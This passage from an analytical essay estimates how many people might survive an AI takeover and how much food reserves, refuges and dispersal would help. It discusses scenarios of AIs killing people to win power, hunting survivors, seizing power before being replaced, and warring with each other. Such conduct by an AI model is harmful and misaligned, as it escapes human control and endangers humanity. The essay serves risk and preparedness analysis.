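| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people in expectation | Little of the extinction, some of the other deaths |
| AIs that want to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths | Almost nothing, except by delay |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | About 25% of people in expectation | A good deal of both |

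The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%.

To get the first row, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough. That gives a 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% chance that the AI has such a motive and it is enough. He then allows for stronger motives, which he thinks are 30% likely and would usually be enough, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including the 15% chance that it kills everyone.

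The 15% covers cases where the factories keep growing and nothing people do makes the Earth livable again. The other ten percentage points are more interesting for a planner because they cover cases where most people die but some survive. Skill at farming may matter a lot to those survivors if the AI only stops early, but it hardly matters if the AI picks them and feeds them.

AIs that want people dead would look for the ones who hid, so adaptability does least in the second row.

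The takeover is different because an AI that kills to win doesn't need to kill everyone. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds much more than killing 30%. He also points out that human coups usually kill a small share of the population. A reader objected that coup leaders hold back because they want subjects to rule and buyers for their minerals, and an AI wants neither. That is a fair reason to expect more deaths than in a coup, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to hunt for survivors after it has won, so people who live through the epidemic or the war may be left alone.

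Suppose that better preparation would prevent 2% of the extinctions in each of the first two rows and 30% of those in the third. The chance of extinction would fall by

15 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.3 ≈ 1.9 points,

and 1.5 of those points come from the takeover itself.

Adaptability could do far more to reduce deaths short of extinction. On Greenblatt's figures, a takeover would cause an expected 0.75 × 0.35 × 8.2 billion, or about 2.2 billion, such deaths. Preventing 1% of them would save over 21 million people in expectation, even if the chance of extinction stayed the same.

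In a later comment on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad, from 25% to about 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If that figure replaces the 15% for expansion and the other two rows stay the same, total extinction risk after a takeover rises to about a third, and all of the increase comes from expansion, where adaptability does little.

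### Levin's all-or-nothing forecast

Levin expects either few people or nearly everyone to die. He gives a 29% chance to extinction or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions, 8% to a death toll between 1% and 99% of humanity, and 63% to a toll below 1%.

Besides the desperate resistance he expects, he has two reasons for thinking the middle is narrow. First, defences tend to keep deaths low until they break. Hospitals do this in an epidemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, after which massacres can follow quickly. Second, he draws a comparison with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but roughly half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills about half the passengers.

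Levin's comparison with airliners assumes that a disaster strikes everyone together, which is the point in dispute. Passengers share one fuselage and hit the ground at the same moment, but people live on every continent except Antarctica, and a war or epidemic reaches them at different times. The comparison suits heat better, since a planet that is too hot everywhere endangers everyone at once.

His three percentages add up to 100, so he gives no probability to the outcome that people who trust in adaptability have in mind, where more than 99% of humanity dies and the rest live on by themselves. By contrast, one reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover kills more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it then kills everyone, which left about a 17% chance of a small number of survivors. The reader later cut the 50% to 20%. If the two-thirds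 still held, the chance of such survivors would be about 7%.

Levin also says that people should expect 89% of humanity to die "conditional on takeover", far above Greenblatt's 50%. Much of the difference may come from what counts as a takeover. If deaths average about 50% in Levin's middle case, his expected toll is 29 + 4 = 33%, and 33 is 89% of 37. The 89% therefore holds only if takeovers are the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die. Greenblatt also counts takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If a third of Levin's remaining 63% of cases were such takeovers, his figure would fall to 33 ÷ 58, or 57%, close to Greenblatt's.

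### Estimates of something else

Other figures are based on different assumptions and measure different outcomes. One comes from the December 2025 poll in which Denkenberger took part, and another from a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Outcome | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | An AI takeover | Nobody left within 300 years | About 25% |
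| Levin | Superintelligence | Extinction or a tiny captive remnant | 29% |
| Christiano | An AI takeover | Billions of deaths | About 50% |
| December 2025 poll, 12 answers | AI with broadly human abilities | Mass loss of life | Median 15% |
| February 2026 survey, 59 answers | Nothing | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The poll is tiny and anyone could answer it. "Mass loss of life" also covers anything from one person in ten dying to everyone dying, so we can't tell from the 15% how many voters expected survivors.

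The survey has better-informed respondents but can't settle this question, because it merges extinction with disempowerment. The people on the islands have lost control of the world whether they live for 300 years or die in the first winter, so adaptability could save all of them without changing the survey answer. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and another thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, found a similar gap by collecting past events that an AI takeover might resemble. The expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the odds of extinction, though Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough.

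Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means extinction to some insiders and the collapse of civilisation to others, and that no scientific method can determine the odds. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the RAND team similarly doubted such forecasts were much use for policy. These doubts are a good reason not to rely on any single number, but a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether, since a planner who refuses to estimate *s* still has to decide how much grain to buy.

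### Takeovers that fail

When a takeover fails, or people stop it, *s* and *q* are both close to 1. Nothing is left to keep heating the planet or hunt survivors, so they face something more like an ordinary catastrophe, though perhaps a very large one. Preparation helps more in this case than in any other.

Several attempts to seize power could fail before one succeeds. Developers usually replace a model within about a year, so a power-seeking model may try early, at poor odds, rather than lose its chance. In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, a reader argued that rival AIs would hurry too, each fearing that another might move first. The same reader worried that an AI with enough robots to rebuild might start a nuclear war to cripple humanity. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the reader largely conceded. That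 could still mean up to about two billion deaths, and nearly all the survivors would need to be fed.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, warns that drastic measures against a rogue AI could themselves wreck power and communications. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND has run four times, in which players acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players gave priority to sturdier infrastructure and to a response plan made in advance.

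Hunger may then kill more people than the attack does. ALLFED, the organisation Denkenberger co-founded, claims that if a catastrophe cuts food production by 5% or more, hunger will probably kill far more people than the catastrophe itself. Five per cent of the world's food feeds about 410 million people. The world could cover that gap by feeding less grain to animals and wasting less, so the claim depends on governments hoarding food and on poor countries being unable to buy it. It can't be true of a catastrophe that kills most people directly, but it is quite plausible for a failed takeover that leaves billions alive without reliable power or trade.

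Food reserves help most in this case because they only have to last until trade resumes. An adult can live on about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, or 220 kilograms a year, so a year's food for a million people weighs 220,000 tonnes, about three large shiploads. If the pumps stopped, cities would run short of water sooner than food. ALLFED's work in 2025 covered the vulnerability of urban water supplies, sudden losses of infrastructure, and disruptions to the food trade.

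Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues' *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* compares preparing for a world without working industry with spending on AI safety. They are 50 to 88% confident that about the first $40 million would do more good if spent on preparation, although they think AI safety deserves more money in total. Two of the four researchers work at ALLFED, which would be an obvious recipient. However, the comparison treats the two as rival causes, and a failed AI takeover could itself stop industry, so some of the money spent on preparation also reduces deaths from AI.

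Refuges matter less here than protection for people who stay at work. RAND researchers studied three kinds of pandemic: one that spreads fast, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one whose pathogen grows throughout the environment. For the first two, they recommend bigger stockpiles of respirators and air cleaners, above all for the workers who keep water, power and hospitals running. They see a need for sealed buildings where people could live for a long time only in the third, and recommend more research on them. A respirator for a power-station engineer may save more people than a bed in a bunker, because thousands depend on the station.

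In this case, it makes more sense to scatter the food stores. Ten warehouses in ten regions are harder to lose than one large one, and they put food within reach of more people if trucks have no fuel. Moving everyone to remote villages would be a mistake, because recovery needs ports, factories and people who can run them.

Households can prepare too. *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* offers a short checklist for "severe but survivable disruptions to daily life" and sets aside the case in which everyone dies. That division is right, because a few weeks of food and water would help in many failed takeovers but not if the oceans boiled.

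### Wars between AIs

Christiano's main worry after a takeover is war between powerful AIs. In his reply on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares doubted there would be drawn-out fights over resources, because a single AI might gain a decisive advantage easily.

Researchers disagree about whether such wars are likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that handing decisions to AI agents could make conflicts faster and larger, although AIs might also help to settle disputes and monitor agreements. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that superintelligent AIs might cooperate more easily than people do, because they can communicate quickly and might be able to inspect each other's workings. Even if AIs avoided war with each other, they could still cover the Earth with factories.

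What preparation can do depends on how long the war lasts and on who wins. Take a refuge with food for two years. If there is a 60% chance that the war ends within two years, a 50% chance that the winner then stops damaging the Earth and leaves people alone, and a refuge raises the chance of living that long by 40 points, it adds

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12 points

to its occupants' chance of surviving. A ten-year store might raise the 60% to 90% and the gain to 18 points. If the winner is fully indifferent and keeps expanding, the 50% falls towards zero and the extra eight years of food buy time and little else.

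Dispersal helps more when AIs are at war with each other than in either of the other two cases. They would strike each other's power stations, data centres, mines and launch sites, so the damage would be very uneven at first. A refuge is safest far from all of these, and also far from cheap electricity, rich ore and anything else an AI in a hurry might seize. An abandoned mine with its own hydroelectric dam would therefore be a very dangerous shelter, even though it looks like an excellent one.

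But dispersal does little if one side uses a weapon that spreads by itself, or if both sides build so fast that the climate changes everywhere. Survivors would need stored air filters in the first case and shelters that can cope with more heat in the second.

### An AI that spares people but doesn't feed them

If an AI stops expanding in time but leaves people to feed themselves, *s* and *q* are high, as in a failed takeover. But trade and industry don't come back, because the AI has kept the ports and factories. A food reserve therefore has to last until people can harvest enough by themselves.

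If 1,000 people in a valley need three years to clear new land and find crops that suit the changed climate, they need 660 tonnes of grain. With only 220 tonnes, they could feed everyone for one year or a third of the people for three. Sharing equally would be decent but might leave nobody alive in the third year. Planners can avoid that choice by stocking fewer places for longer, though this would help fewer people.

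After the first few years, seeds may be more useful than stored grain if they suit the new conditions. Local varieties chosen for today's weather could fail in a world that is 5 °C hotter. A refuge should hold crops from warmer and drier places as well as its own, along with the tools and written instructions for growing them. Spreading survivors out helps for the same reason, but only if they live in different climates. Ten villages in one river basin would face the same drought, and nobody can know in advance which regions the AI will leave livable.

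Hiding could backfire if the AI plans to move people into shelters before conditions become fatal, because a well-hidden group might miss its only chance to survive. If the AI were instead removing survivors, the group would be safer staying hidden.

A group that can still grow food risks a lot by calling attention to itself, but once its last crop has failed, it has almost nothing to lose. So the sensible plan is to keep a radio, stay quiet while the refuge works, and call for help when it stops working, though the AI may have finished collecting people by then.

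### Many lives or a few survivors

A planner with a fixed budget may have to choose between saving many people in a milder disaster and keeping a few alive in a worse one. In an invented example, the same money buys either a year's food for a million people or a sealed refuge that supports 1,000 people for ten years.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a failed takeover. The food would then save 500,000 people and the refuge 900. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of an outcome that leaves the Earth barely livable after several bad years. In that outcome, a one-year store makes no lasting difference, but the refuge raises humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points.

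The food saves 0.2 × 500,000 = 100,000 people in expectation. The refuge saves 180 people and raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. The two are equally good if humanity's survival is worth about 50 million lives, not counting the people in the refuge. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations would set that value far higher and build the refuge, but the food is the better choice if only people alive today count.

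The answer depends heavily on the ten-point figure. If other groups would probably have survived anyway, or the refuge would probably have failed, the refuge might add only 0.1 points in that 2% of cases. Humanity's future would then have to be worth five billion lives for the refuge to be the better choice.

### Common errors

A forecaster who checks for survivors on only one date can mistake delayed extinction for survival. Suppose an AI's heat output keeps doubling every two years from today's level. People who die at 7 °C of warming would last about 18 years, and people with shelters that work at 54 °C would last about 25. Checking at 20 years would make adaptability look decisive, even though everyone would be dead by year 30. It is better to estimate survival at several dates, including a late one such as Greenblatt's 300 years, and to report the extra years of life separately.

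People also compare figures that rest on different assumptions. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is far below Greenblatt's 25%, but his figure assumes an AI takeover and theirs doesn't. Leaving aside their different definitions and dates, someone who put the chance of a takeover at 1.5% could accept both. The disagreement would then be about whether AIs take over, and arguments about whether islanders or goatherds could survive wouldn't help settle it.

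Another mistake is to credit adaptability for survival that would result from the AI's restraint. Greenblatt gives humanity a 75% chance of surviving a takeover, mostly because he believes the AI will have some motive to spare people, so his estimate is weak evidence of human resilience.

Treating separate chances as independent causes trouble in both directions. In his later comments, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people to keep them alive, and a 75% chance that trade would give them a reason to, if they respond to such trade and nobody pays more for something else. If these were independent and the conditions held, the chance of at least one would be

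1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%.

But he agreed that they are linked, because both depend partly on how common kindness is among powerful minds. If one fails, the other is more likely to fail too, so the combined chance is lower than 84%.

The same applies to the two ways survivors can die. An AI that cares a little about people is more likely to stop its factories and to call off its drones, which raises both *s* and *q*. Slow growth can raise *s* but lower *q*, because it delays the damage to the Earth but also gives survivors time to rebuild until they look dangerous. So *q* has to be the chance that the AI leaves people alone in the cases where the damage has stopped, and *d* has to be the difference adaptability makes in the cases where the damage has stopped and the AI leaves people alone.

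Averages can hide this. Imagine that half of all possible AIs care slightly about people and half don't.

| | *s* | *q* | *d* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that cares slightly | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.3 points |
| AI that doesn't care | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.0 points |
| Average of each column | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 3.1 points |

The first AI has a low *d* because it would feed people or keep the Earth comfortable, and the second has a high *d* because people would have to survive without help. The true gain is the average of the two gains, 3.1 points. Multiplying the averages of *s*, *q* and *d* instead gives 8.2 points, more than twice as much, because in this example adaptability matters most under the AI that is least likely to leave anyone alive.
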